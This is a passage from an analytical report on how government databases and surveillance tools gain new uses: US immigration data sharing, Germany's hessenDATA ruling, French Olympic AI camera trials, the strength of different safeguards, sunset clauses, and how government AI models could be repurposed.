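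The appeals court also refused to revive SAVE during the appeal, deciding only that the government had not made a strong enough case for a temporary reprieve. EPIC goes too far in describing this as upholding Sooknanan's ruling. Democracy Docket's *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid* reports that the judges noted states had maintained their voter rolls for decades without the new system. On 8 September the government took its request to the Supreme Court, arguing in the Department of Homeland Security's *DHS v League of Women Voters Stay Application* (2026) that the groups had no standing to sue.

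In March 2026 Trump also ordered DHS to use SAVE and other federal data to list the eligible citizens in each state. *Split High Court Stays Injunction On Trump Voter Data* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in August the Supreme Court temporarily let the order go ahead because the states challenging it had probably sued too early. The government could therefore draw up the lists, but could not use the new SAVE to do it. By mid-October its wider effort to collect voter data from the states had mostly failed, according to *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (News From The States, 2026).

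### The software immigration officers use

ICE officers can look up addresses in ELITE, a Palantir app. Fortune (2026), citing the news site 404 Media, reports that ELITE draws on Medicaid data, shows potential targets on a map and gives each address a "confidence score". Court filings confirm that ICE gave Palantir Medicaid data it should not have had, but not that officers saw those records in the app.

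ELITE is part of a longer relationship between ICE and Palantir. In April 2025 ICE awarded Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for a system called ImmigrationOS. The contract papers describe software that helps ICE choose whom to arrest first, track who has left the country and manage cases through to deportation. Palantir told NPR that its customers control their own data and that its staff see the data only to help with integration and analysis. If so, ICE alone is responsible for ensuring the data are used only for lawful purposes.

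AI plays a smaller part in this than the publicity suggests. Much of the work is linking records about the same person, which agencies could do long before modern AI if the records shared a name and a number. The clearest example of generative AI is in the 2025 DHS inventory of AI systems, which lists a Palantir tool that uses a language model to summarise and translate tips the public sends to ICE, so that staff can find urgent ones faster. A poor summary could make a vague or malicious tip look more solid than it is.

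An officer in a hurry could also mistake the confidence score, which estimates whether a person lives at an address, for an estimate of whether ICE may lawfully deport them. Some patients will have moved or gained legal status since a state recorded their details. The Medicaid records that researchers receive are almost two years old, though CMS probably has newer ones.

### Reports of one central database

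Since 2025 journalists have reported plans to merge federal records into a single database. *Privacy under siege*, a Brookings Institution article by Stephanie Pell, examines those reports and what the plans would mean under the Privacy Act. The court records show the IRS and CMS sending files to ICE, and DHS combining immigration and Social Security data in SAVE, but they do not show one database that also contains everyone's tax and health records.

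The government may not need a single central database to combine these records. Tax, Medicaid and Social Security records can all contain a person's Social Security number, so software can join them whenever two agencies agree to share. The EU set out the links between its databases in legislation, whereas in the United States a contractor received a file on millions of patients through a chat message.

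## Police data analysis in Germany and AI video surveillance in France

Palantir, whose software ICE uses to find people, also supplies police in several German states. German police use the software mainly to search their own records, so they don't need access to tax or health databases. France similarly added software to analyse the pictures from its surveillance cameras. Both changes let the authorities learn more from data they already collected. The main limit on these tools was a test set by the Constitutional Court in Germany and an end date written into the law in France.

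### What Hesse's platform joins together

Hesse bought Palantir's Gotham software in 2017 and runs it under the name hessenDATA. The state parliament passed a law for it a year later. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 16 February 2023* (2023) describes three databases that the platform copies automatically and updates at regular intervals:

- POLAS, which holds law enforcement records
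- ComVor, the case management system for all police proceedings
- CRIME-ST, which holds "preventive" data for future investigations.

The platform also uses police telexes, telecoms records and the contents of seized phones. The telecoms records include radio cell queries, which show the phones that connected to a particular mast. One such query produces about 100,000 items of data. Police can add records from other states, federal agencies and foreign countries on request, and data from social networks if a court approves.

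ComVor adds the most bystanders because it records witnesses, people who report crimes and people in traffic accidents. The state interior ministry told the court that nobody in the system was "uninvolved" in the police sense, since any entry about a person made that person involved. Under that definition, a rule protecting uninvolved people would protect nobody in the database.

Suppose an officer investigating explosions at cash machines has one phone number. The platform might show that the number was saved in a phone seized in a drugs case, that its owner once had a car accident with another driver, and that the other driver's phone was near an earlier explosion. None of these records is suspicious alone, but together they could make the other driver a suspect. The 2018 law let police look for connections between people, groups, objects and events, filter out unimportant information and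 analyse the data statistically. It did not limit the methods, so police could also have searched for unusual patterns without starting from a suspect or a search term.

By December 2022, 2,099 people had access to hessenDATA, and police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In 12,000 of these, they were trying to prevent listed crimes before any specific danger had arisen.

The state government argued that conventional searches could not cope with the volume of data in terrorism and organised crime cases, especially under time pressure. It also cited the murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU, which police in different parts of Germany had failed to connect. The court accepted that automated analysis could help prevent serious crime and that no milder method would work equally well. The NSU example is weaker support for hessenDATA, because the platform does not automatically include other states'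 databases.

### Why analysing lawful records is a new interference

The court first asked whether police may reuse the data. Police may use existing data as a lead if the same authority uses them for the same task and to protect the same legal interests. For a new purpose, the court applies a test called **hypothetical recollection**, which asks whether the constitution would allow police to collect the data again, by similarly intrusive means, for that purpose.

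For example, police tapping a phone in a kidnapping case might hear about a plan to burn down an occupied house. They could use the recording because the new crime is comparably serious and they have a specific lead. They could not use it to investigate a stolen bicycle, since tapping a phone for that would be disproportionate.

The test is looser than its name suggests, because the recording does not have to give police the level of suspicion they would need for a new phone tap. The exceptions are data from bugs in private homes and from remote computer searches, which police may reuse only if there is an acute or at least a sufficiently identifiable danger.

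Unlike the GDPR's compatibility test, hypothetical recollection also binds the legislature, so a German parliament cannot avoid it by passing a law that authorises the new use. But police can apply the test only if they know how each item was obtained, and everyone who addressed this at the hearing agreed that police were not labelling the data in practice. The court did not decide whether Hesse had broken the rules on reuse, because the complainants had not argued that point sufficiently.

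The second question was whether the analysis needs its own justification. The judges observed that purpose limitation dates from a time when people compared records by hand, which limited how much they could find out. Software removes much of that limit and can produce a profile of someone's movements, habits and relationships that no single record contains. The court therefore treated automated analysis as a separate interference with the right to control one's personal data, even if police had collected every item lawfully. Vavoula made a similar argument about the EU's identity repository, but the German court's ruling is binding law.

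### How the threshold moves

The court required police to have a stronger reason for running analyses that can reveal more, so the threshold varies between platforms.

| Effect of the analysis | What police need |
|---|---|
| **Serious**, such as detailed profiles or a high risk that bystanders become suspects | An identifiable danger to especially important interests, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
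| **Less serious**, because the law limits the data and methods | Either an identifiable danger and a considerable crime to prevent, or an especially important interest to protect |
| **Slight**, because officers could have found the same things more slowly by hand, or the results concern only places | Compliance with purpose limitation |

To establish an identifiable danger, police must have specific facts that let them say what kind of incident threatens, that it will happen within a foreseeable time and that particular people are involved.

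A legislature that wants a lower threshold for police data analysis can exclude data about bystanders, biometric data or records obtained through intrusive surveillance, and it can require officers to add files by hand for each case. It can also restrict the method. Searching for a known suspect's name interferes less with people's rights than an open search for statistical patterns, and a program that rates how dangerous a person is interferes more than either.

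Self-learning systems can be particularly intrusive because they may refine suspect profiles or create new ones that officers cannot check. The German judges cited the CJEU's similar concern in the air passenger case. They also warned that private or foreign software suppliers might manipulate or access data unnoticed. Police may use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards, and a legislature that wants to allow analysis before there is an identifiable danger must explicitly exclude these systems.

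Hesse and Hamburg argued that their police did not do everything the laws allowed, and that the technology did not yet make it possible. The court replied that it had to judge what the laws allowed. Hamburg had replaced "analysis" with "interpretation" in its law to show that it did not mean self-learning software, but the court found no real difference between the two words. This part of the ruling protects people against later software upgrades, since a vague law cannot pass merely because today's software is limited.

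The court ruled against both laws because they set almost no limits on data or methods and did not require an identifiable danger. It struck down Hamburg's power, which police had never used, and gave Hesse until 30 September 2023 to replace its own. Until then, police in Hesse could use the power only if they suspected that a serious crime had been committed, expected similar crimes that would endanger people or the state, and gave written reasons. The ruling left in place the separate power to avert an existing danger.

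### New laws and new complaints

The judgment prompted a wave of legislation, according to Bäuerle's *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (2026). He notes that in almost three dozen earlier decisions on security agencies' data powers, the court had also asked for improvements without rejecting the tool. Legislatures therefore had good reason to expect that the court would uphold a better-drafted law.

Hesse revised its law in 2023. *Verfassungsbeschwerde* (Singelnstein, 2024) challenged several parts of the new version before the Constitutional Court. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, the civil liberties group behind the complaint, says the platform can still include uninvolved people, particularly through radio cell data. It also objects that the legislature left essential rules to the police. In 2025 the Greens, who had been in the state government when Hesse bought the software, challenged the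 law in the state's own constitutional court (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen im Hessischen Landtag, *Normenkontrollantrag*, 2025).

The revision does not appear to have reduced use. In a March 2026 statement to the Constitutional Court, the CCC, a German hackers' association, cited press research that found 15,000 uses a year, or about 60 per working day. Uses may have been counted differently for the earlier figure of 14,000, but the new figure does not suggest that police now reserve the platform for exceptional cases.

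The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Information and resources on automated data analysis* lists two other cases, in North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria. North Rhine-Westphalia extensively amended its law in late 2025, and in February 2026 the Constitutional Court declined to hear the group's complaint against it. Police there may still use Gotham, but the court's refusal does not mean it has approved the new law. In Bavaria, police used their version of Gotham, VeRA, for at least a year without a legal basis, according to the group. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) argues in its complaint that the Bavarian law is also too unclear, partly because it refers to provisions passed by other legislatures. The complaints against Hesse and Bavaria were still pending in late 2026.

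Other states have followed. *Automatisierte Datenanalyse*, a page of reports by the news site Netzpolitik, covers a police bill in Saxony-Anhalt that experts rejected and plans for AI surveillance in Thuringia. Baden-Württemberg's draft law describes automated analysis as a way for police to search their existing data systematically. That description makes the tool sound like an improved search function, although the court had explained why it can do much more.

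Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislators make so little use of the limits the court described, especially the choice of databases. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, goes further and argues that copying records on suspects, victims and witnesses into a permanent pool is a serious interference even before anyone searches it, and that the current powers are unconstitutional because they set no storage periods. His point is strong for a platform that copies whole databases, but would matter less for one that opened only the files needed for each investigation and deleted the copies afterwards.

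### The federal plans

The federal government tried to introduce automated analysis in 2024, but the Bundesrat, which represents the states, blocked the bill. In March 2026 the Bundesministerium des Innern's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026) proposed a new section 9b on data analysis for the Federal Criminal Police Office. The cabinet's version, which has the same title (Bundesregierung, 2026), reached parliament in May. Two companion bills cover terrorism and criminal procedure. The criminal procedure bill, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, would also let state investigators analyse data automatically and compare faces with images on the internet. None of the states could reliably estimate the extra cost.

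In the terrorism bill, also published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the government argues that police need AI and automated analysis to process steadily growing amounts of data. The detectives' union BDK (2026) supports the change to criminal procedure because offenders now plan crimes digitally, divide up the work and operate across borders. These are good reasons to let software sort millions of messages on a seized server, but they do not by themselves justify including accident witnesses' data in the analysis.

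Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, objects that the criminal procedure bill sets the thresholds too low and does not require a judge's approval. She also fears that the software will increasingly help decide which patterns count as suspicious. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026) considered most of the interior ministry's two earlier drafts unconstitutional. At a parliamentary hearing in September, experts' views ranged from approval to complete rejection, according to *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026). *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026) still described the powers as "planned" on 20 October.

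Such platforms also have to comply with the EU's AI Act, and Pfeffer (2026) concludes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that they usually count as high-risk systems.

### Training AI on police records

German legislators have also begun to let police use stored personal data to build software. The police laws of Hamburg and Baden-Württemberg now include provisions on training and testing AI. At federal level, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung*, the blocked 2024 bill, would have rewritten section 22 of the Federal Criminal Police Office Act to cover processing "for further purposes", including software training. The interior ministry's 2026 draft would change the same section.

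The usual condition is that developers need real, unaltered data, or that removing or masking people's identities would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The condition becomes easier to meet as a database grows, because anonymising millions of free-text reports takes much more work than anonymising a few hundred. Police are also likely to be the first to judge how much effort is reasonable.

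The hypothetical recollection test is a poor fit for AI training. Police could not tap someone's phone to improve a program, so a strict reading would rule out training on the recording. They also have no specific lead, which the test normally requires for a new purpose. Supporters can reply that training does not target anyone in the data, the same reasoning that underlies Europol's training power. That distinction is reasonable for software that transcribes interviews but less convincing for software that predicts suspects, because data about people in old police files would help determine whom officers investigate next.

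### The French Olympics law

France allowed AI video surveillance for the first time in a law of 19 May 2023, passed for the Paris Olympics. Article 10 permitted a trial at sports, recreational and cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. A government decree listed eight things the software could look for:

- abandoned objects
- weapons
- people or vehicles going the wrong way
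- people or vehicles in a forbidden area
- someone on the ground after a fall
- crowd surges
- overcrowding
- fires.

The software analyses pictures from fixed cameras or drones and alerts an operator if it detects one of these events. The operator looks at the picture and decides whether to send anyone. The law banned facial recognition, all other biometric identification, and automatic links with other databases. An alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about a person.

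This use is narrower than the German one because the software looks for events and does not need to identify anyone. But it continuously examines everyone in a crowd, who previously appeared on screens that might have gone unwatched. In La Quadrature du Net (2023), five civil society groups set out their objections to this first legal authorisation.

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) upheld the use of the software subject to reservations. One requires prefects, the government's local representatives, to end an authorisation as soon as the conditions for it are no longer met. In a submission quoted in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, France's Defender of Rights, an official watchdog, warned that people could not in practice challenge a prefect's order before an urgent applications judge in time.

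### How well the software worked

An official committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux evaluated the trial and published its results in early 2025. Performance varied widely by event type:

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| **Forbidden areas and wrong-way movement** | Generally satisfactory |
| **Overcrowding** | Mixed, with difficulty counting people in dense crowds |
| **Abandoned objects** | Unreliable, with many false alarms |
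| **Crowd surges, falls, fires and weapons** | Weak results or too few cases to judge |

The differences are partly due to the nature of the tasks. An operator can mark off a forbidden area by drawing a line on the picture, and the software only has to detect when a person crosses it. An abandoned suitcase, however, looks the same as one whose owner is standing a few metres away. Fires and weapons are also rare, so most alarms for them may be false, as with air passengers.

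The government's best argument is that staff cannot watch hundreds of screens at once, and a quick warning about overcrowding could prevent people from being crushed. The trial gave only limited support for this. The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, found the results too limited and fragmentary to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and favoured extending the trial.

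### Attempts to extend the trial

The end date changed twice before the trial began. According to Revue Politique, the French data protection authority reviewed a draft that ended the trial on 31 December 2024. The government's bill then extended it to 30 June 2025, and parliament settled on 31 March 2025.

In early 2025 legislators amended a transport security bill to extend the trial into 2027. On 24 April, after the trial had expired, the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill (La Quadrature du Net, 2025). The council did not rule on whether a longer trial would violate people's privacy, so legislators could propose the same measure again in a more suitable bill.

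Article 35 of the bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps then revived the trial until 2027, even though it would end more than two years before the Games. According to an opposition amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the article also widened the group of people who could receive alerts. In another amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, Green deputies proposed limiting the trial to September 2029 through March 2030. *Amendement N° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025) would have deleted the article, but the committee rejected it.

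In a committee debate published by the Assemblée nationale, one supporter responded to the complaint about dates. The deputy said that the first trial had started too late for proper testing and that France would repeat the mistake if it waited. The deputy also defended the 2027 limit, saying that an experiment should not go on for ever.

The extension became law, but legislators soon tried to move the date again. A later bill included an article that would let the trial run until 31 December 2030. Deputies removed the article, but others tabled amendments to restore it, including two published by the Assemblée nationale. According to one, the permitted aims would stay strictly the same. The other proposed an "extension" of the trial's scope as well as its duration, to cover images from certain buildings and other places. If parliament accepted that version, software introduced for Olympic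 crowds over a few weeks could become part of everyday security.

### What the court test and the end date achieved

The German judgment forced legislatures to write down limits that police could previously set for themselves. It also gave opponents precise questions to ask about each new law. But a platform can stay in use while a court considers the next complaint. Almost five years passed between Hesse's first law and the judgment, and the complaint against the revised law had been pending for more than two years by late 2026.

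The French law's end date put the burden of acting on those who wanted to keep using the software. Once the date passed, the authorities had no legal basis for using it until parliament voted again, and nobody had to win a lawsuit to stop them. The law also produced an official evaluation, whereas Hesse's 2018 law never led to a public evaluation of hessenDATA on a comparable scale.

The clause was weak because it let legislators renew the trial without showing that it had worked. Supporters could cite poor or incomplete results as a reason for more testing, and could have cited good results as a reason to make the system permanent. A stricter clause could have set a minimum success rate for each event type and allowed renewal only for the types that met it. Based on the 2025 results, detecting people in forbidden areas might have qualified, but detecting abandoned objects probably would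 not have.

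## Which safeguards failed and which held

The French end date stopped the camera software for a time, and the German court test made several states rewrite their police laws. Most safeguards in the other cases had similarly mixed results. In the table, a safeguard "held" if the authority seeking the data did not get them, or got them only on the safeguard's terms.

| System | Original purpose | Route of change | Safeguard in place | Result |
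|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Eurodac** | Assigning asylum claims | Amendment | Access conditions | Held and later overruled |
| **EU identity repository** | Separate border, visa, asylum and criminal records tasks | Links between systems | Physically separate databases | Held and later overruled |
| **Entry/Exit System** | Recording short stays | Police access from the start | Access conditions | Too early to judge |
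| **Europol's files** | Analysing data on people linked to crime | Later legalisation | Regulator's order | Overruled before its first deadline |
| **Belgian passenger records** | Fighting terrorism and serious crime | National law with wider purposes | Court review | Held on purposes, less on scale |
| **German truck toll** | Collecting the toll | Proposed amendments, none passed | Specific statutory ban | Held while demand moved elsewhere |
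| **TraceTogether** | Tracing infections | Existing police power | Ministers' assurance | Failed |
| **Luca** | Tracing infections | Unlawful request | Specific statutory ban | Failed in Mainz |
| **Corona-Warn-App** | Warning contacts | None | No central store of contacts | Held, but no known request |
| **British passport photos** | Proving identity | Stronger search tools | Departmental discretion | Failed |
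| **British custody photos** | Recording people under arrest | Stronger search tools | Court ruling on retention | Failed |
| **US tax records** | Collecting tax | Executive agreement | Tax secrecy law | Failed for 47,289 addresses, then held in court |
| **Medicaid records** | Running health insurance | Executive agreement | Assurance to patients, then court orders | Assurance failed, orders held only in part |
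| **SAVE** | Checking benefit claims | Links between systems | Public notice, then court review | Notice failed, then a court intervened |
| **hessenDATA** | Handling separate police cases | Stronger search tools | Court review | Held on paper, but use continued |
| **French cameras** | Watching public places | Stronger search tools | Sunset clause | Held and later overruled |

### Six routes to a new use

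Amending the law is the most public way to expand a database's use. When the EU opened Eurodac to police, it published a proposal first, so the European Data Protection Supervisor could object and anyone could ask why police needed the fingerprints. But an amendment can also cover records that people supplied under the old rules.

Links between systems are harder to argue about because officials can truthfully say that nobody has gained access to a new database. Stronger search tools may require no change to the law or the records, which is why the British passport searches could run for years before the public knew about them.

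Legalising a new use of data afterwards and arranging it by executive agreement both leave the legislature out until the use has begun. Europol kept unsorted data before lawmakers approved the practice. ICE obtained tax and Medicaid records under agreements that Congress never voted on, so judges were the first outsiders to examine them closely.

Where police have access from the start, as in the Entry/Exit System, there is no later change for anyone to contest.

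TraceTogether and Luca followed none of these routes. Singapore's police already had the legal power to obtain TraceTogether data, and the authorities in Mainz broke the law when they obtained Luca data.

A single system can also change in several ways, one after another. Lawmakers amended Eurodac's purposes, then linked it to other databases, and have now required facial recognition. Once police have lawful access to a database, adding a better search tool can look like a routine upgrade.

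### Why expansions tend to last

Koops relates function creep to ratchet effects, in which a policy moves easily in one direction and rarely goes back. Hartzog (2024) suggests in *Privacy Nicks* that this might happen as surveillance becomes normal through many small intrusions that the law ignores.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule dispute that the ratchet exists. Their article on emergency powers, *Accommodating emergencies*, objects that the theory has no mechanism to explain why government powers can rise but not fall. It attributes the growth of executive power to long-term technological and demographic change.

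State databases show part of the missing mechanism. Once an agency has built a connection and trained its staff, keeping the connection is easy, while removing it means telling users that a search they rely on no longer works. The US government's defence of SAVE followed this pattern. But Posner's explanation fits other cases better. The Home Office needed only suitable software and a request from police, not an emergency, to start searching passport photos.

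Governments sometimes give up powers when the conditions that produced them change. Malmö University's *The Cliquet Effect and Antiterrorism Legislation* (2025) gives two examples: South Africa repealed its apartheid-era Internal Security Act in 1991, and Italy gradually withdrew emergency anti-terrorism measures as political violence subsided. Singapore likewise shut down TraceTogether once it no longer needed contact tracing. Toll and passport databases have no natural end because governments will go on collecting tolls and issuing passports indefinitely.

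### The safeguards in order

This ranking orders the safeguards from strongest to weakest, mainly by who can remove each one and how hard that would be, because there are too few cases to compare success rates.

1. Designs that leave nothing to request. Removing the Corona-Warn-App's protection would have required new software, not just a new law. The legal scholar Paul Bernal, cited in Kornweitz's essay for the AI Now Institute, writes that the risk of function creep is present whenever someone holds data. The top rank rests on this reasoning more than on experience.

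2. Deletion, once it has happened. No parliament can vote deleted records back into existence. A deadline for deletion is much weaker, because lawmakers can extend it, as they did for irregular border crossers in Eurodac. Officials can also miss it, as British police did with custody photos, or overlook copies, as ICE did with Medicaid files.

3. Specific statutory bans. The German toll ban has lasted more than twenty years. Only parliament can lift it, and it would have to do so openly, in a debate about that one question. Luca's ban was less reliable because so many separate offices had to apply it.

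4. Court review. A ruling based on the EU Charter or a constitution binds legislatures as well as agencies, so it is harder to remove than a ban. It ranks lower because it usually comes after the new use has begun. The Belgian case took six years. Courts also tend to ask for a better law instead of ending the practice, and some potential claimants, including the EDPS in the Europol case, cannot get a ruling at all.

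5. Access conditions. Police rarely searched Eurodac under the old conditions, although low demand may be part of the reason. The weakness is that a condition that blocks many requests starts to look like an obstacle. Naarttijärvi's essay on Verfassungsblog gives a Swedish example. A 2007 law allowed preventive surveillance only if there were particular reasons to assume that a person would commit certain serious crimes. An evaluation found this hard to satisfy in practice, and in 2015 legislators replaced it with a test of "significant risk".

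6. Sunset clauses. They end a power without a lawsuit, but a legislature can renew it by an ordinary vote. The evidence on them is large enough to need separate treatment below.

7. Regulators' orders. Lawmakers overruled the Europol order in less than six months, and the EDPS had no way to challenge them. An order is probably worth more against an agency that cannot get the law changed. Germany's data protection commissioner achieved more with the toll by asking parliament for a clearer ban.

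8. General purpose clauses. Any later law can add a purpose, and under the US Privacy Act an agency can add one itself by publishing a notice. The clause in the PNR Directive did much better because the CJEU used the Charter to defend it.

9. Stated promises. Whoever makes a promise can withdraw it at no legal cost, and an existing statute can override it, as with TraceTogether.

Bans and court review are similarly effective, and they work best together. The tax secrecy law did not stop the IRS from disclosing addresses, but its precise wording gave judges a clear rule to enforce.

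### Do sunset clauses work?

The United States has repeatedly tested sunset clauses with Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which has had an end date in every version since 2008. It lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their messages to and from Americans. The FBI can search these communications for evidence of crime, which raises the same question as police access to Eurodac.

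Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that an end date changes what happens when Congress does nothing. A temporary power lapses unless both houses vote to renew it, while a permanent power continues until Congress repeals it, which takes two-thirds of each house if the president vetoes the repeal.

Lauenroth illustrates this with the 2002 authorisation for military force in Iraq. In 2021 the House of Representatives voted by 268 to 161 to repeal it, but the Senate never voted, so the authorisation stayed in force. If it had been due to expire that year and House members had held the same views, it would have ended.

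Congress renewed Section 702 without major changes in 2012, then added privacy protections when it renewed it in January 2018 and April 2024. Neither of the later bills won two-thirds of either house, so Lauenroth infers that the protections might not have survived a veto if passed as a separate bill. That assumes the president would have vetoed them, but the argument is plausible.

The later renewals followed revelations about how the agencies had used their powers. Lauenroth accepts that leaks, internal investigations and reports of abuse usually start the debate. An end date therefore helps critics who already have evidence but does little to produce that evidence. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* describes a similar sequence in the case of the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records. Edward Snowden leaked details of the program in 2013, and an approaching end date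 forced Congress to legislate two years later.

*The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (Berman, 2013) argues that sunset clauses make matters worse, because they help overbroad laws pass by leading sceptical legislators to expect that they can correct those laws later, and the serious reassessment never comes.

British and Australian experience supports the second part of that argument. PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* notes that in October 2016 the House of Commons agreed without debate to continue powers to restrict terrorism suspects. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* finds that parliamentary reviews do not always examine whether such laws work or how they affect people's rights. In *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security*, Blackbourn and McGarrity (2016) expected the end date on an Australian intelligence agency's questioning and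 detention powers to make little difference.

Surveillance can also continue after the power authorizing it expires. On 12 June 2026, CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that the power was about to lapse because Congress had not acted. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that it did lapse, but that existing court orders let agencies keep collecting until 17 March 2027. The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees want to renew it before the new Congress meets. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics, who have long sought a warrant requirement, want major reforms first. The lapse has given these critics bargaining power.

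Quandt reports in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* that US state sunset laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice. The research covers regulations and agencies, not surveillance, but the finding fits these cases. The French authorities lost their legal basis for the camera software when the date passed, whereas American agencies could continue for nine months.

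### The democratic case for expansion

Several of these safeguards work by obstructing an elected legislature, and defenders of expansion can fairly question whether that is desirable. The lawmakers who set up Eurodac in 2000 had no more right to decide its purpose than those who revised it in 2024, and they could not foresee later crimes or technology. If a parliament debates a new use in public and votes for it, "function creep" may be little more than a negative label for a decision that critics opposed.

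Reuse can also help the people in the database. Britain's Warm Home Discount takes £150 off the electricity bills of poorer households. According to *Warm Home Discount statistics, 2025 to 2026* (2026), 5.3 million households received it automatically because officials matched benefit records with other data. They made up 96% of the recipients covered by the figures, and only 224,000 had to contact a helpline.

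The matching can reveal very little. The British government's Digital Economy Act register lists an agreement to find Ovo Energy customers who had missed an earlier rebate. Ovo sent electricity meter numbers to the benefits department, which returned them with a marker showing whether each one matched. Ovo could infer from a match that a household received certain benefits, but it did not get the benefit file. The agreement had a stated purpose and ended after less than six months.

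The best evidence for the policing benefits comes from Denmark. When its DNA database began in 2000, it covered only suspects in a few very serious crimes, and only if the profile was essential to an investigation. In 2005 parliament extended it to anyone charged with an offence carrying a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. Within months, the share of charged people added to the database rose from 4% to almost 40%.

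In *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, Anker, Doleac and Landersø compared people charged before and after the change. Registration cut reoffending in the first year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42%, and the effect lasted at least three years. Registration also made police 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to identify people who did reoffend. To separate the two effects, the researchers looked at charges that police brought too soon after the crime for a DNA match to have helped.

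The Danish study is strong evidence that widening a police database can prevent crime, but it applies only partly to the other cases. Everyone in the study had been charged with an offence, while most passport holders and asylum seekers in the European databases are there for reasons unrelated to crime. Deterrence also requires people to know that police can search their data, so undisclosed searches of British passport photos could not have deterred anyone.

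Requiring proof as strong as the Danish findings before every expansion would be unreasonable, because those findings came years after the reform. But governments can reasonably be asked to identify a specific problem before expanding a database and to measure the results before expanding it again. The loosening of Eurodac's conditions in 2024 did not meet that standard.

The appeal to democratic choice is also weaker when the people affected have no vote. Asylum seekers cannot vote in EU elections, and neither can most of the travellers whose data go into the identity repository, so legislators who widen access to their data face little risk of losing their seats. In Sweden, a narrow power over a few deportable foreigners later became a precedent for a wider one, while the plan to tap cables carrying everyone's messages caused an outcry.

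In *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, Posner and Vermeule doubt that courts should give foreigners extra protection during emergencies, or trust executive action less than action authorised by statute. They argue that democracy is no more likely to fail in an emergency, and that judges are less able to correct its failures then. Their argument has less force here because governments run asylum, visa and tax databases in ordinary times. A law can be valid even when the people in the database cannot vote, but a majority vote is then weak evidence that they would accept the new use. The government should therefore have to offer better evidence of need.

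In eight of the sixteen cases in the table (Europol, TraceTogether, Luca, the two British photo collections and the three American systems), the new use began before any legislature had specifically voted for it. The democratic defence cannot justify how those changes began. It applies best to Singapore's law of February 2021, which parliament debated in public, although people had already handed over their data relying on the earlier promise.

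### Cases that never become known

Nearly all of these systems attracted attention because someone expanded them or tried to. Journalists and scholars have little to write about when a database is used only for its original purpose. The ranking may therefore underrate purpose clauses. When an official refuses a detective's request because the law forbids it, the refusal usually leaves no public record, and there could be thousands of such refusals for every known case like Europol's.

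The cases also exclude function creep that nobody has discovered. The British passport searches might still be unknown without freedom of information requests. The cases could therefore make safeguards in general look either worse or better than they are, and nobody can tell how far the two errors cancel out.

The systems also differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Most of the countries have independent courts and an active press, so the ranking may not apply where judges cannot overrule the government.

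Usage figures would help, but few authorities publish them. Even eu-LISA's yearly counts for Eurodac leave out refused requests. The figures for hessenDATA come from a court case and press research. In an essay in Straub (2023), a collection on privacy after 9/11, Ralf Poscher and Michael Kilchling argue that empirical monitoring of state surveillance is long overdue.

Researchers could reduce the selection problem by choosing databases before anything goes wrong. They could take every agreement entered in the Digital Economy Act register in a given year and check later which ended on time, which were renewed and which gained new purposes. The register covers only certain kinds of British data sharing, but it would include the agreements that stayed within their limits.

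## How the use of a government AI model could widen

In most of the cases so far, somebody had to add users, connect systems or install a better search tool before officials could use records for a new purpose. A general-purpose model makes much of that work unnecessary. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that these models form an internal representation of language, which lets them do tasks they were not specifically trained to do.

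Kornweitz's objection that developers build such systems to be repurposed applies fully to government AI models. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists one product, Microsoft Copilot, for summarising meetings, sorting incoming emails and drafting documents. Staff would not need new software to start using it to rank complaints by how credible they seemed.

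### How a model acquires new uses

The simplest way to widen a model's use is to give it a new instruction. An official who wants something new from a database usually has to ask a programmer to write a query or build a new screen, but can instruct a model by typing a sentence. Many AI office assistants also have a standing instruction that an administrator sets for all users, so editing one paragraph can change what thousands of staff get from the tool.

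A model can use more data when it is given a connector, which is a software link for fetching data from another system. In *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, the immigration lawyer Camille Mackler (2026) argues that a targeting model built for immigration enforcement "requires only access to different data" to target citizens. She is right about the technology, but American judges blocked that kind of access in the tax and Medicaid cases.

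Models also make free text, images and audio easier to search. Police in Texas use a tool called Draft One that turns an officer's body camera audio into a draft report in about five minutes, according to 404 Media. In *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026), who worked on the Snowden reporting, recalls that the US National Security Agency once collected far more than it could analyse in real time. Ball concludes that only policy and budgets now prevent total surveillance. Ball's conclusion underrates the problem of errors, but Germany's Constitutional Court had already made a similar point about software that removes the limits of searching by hand.

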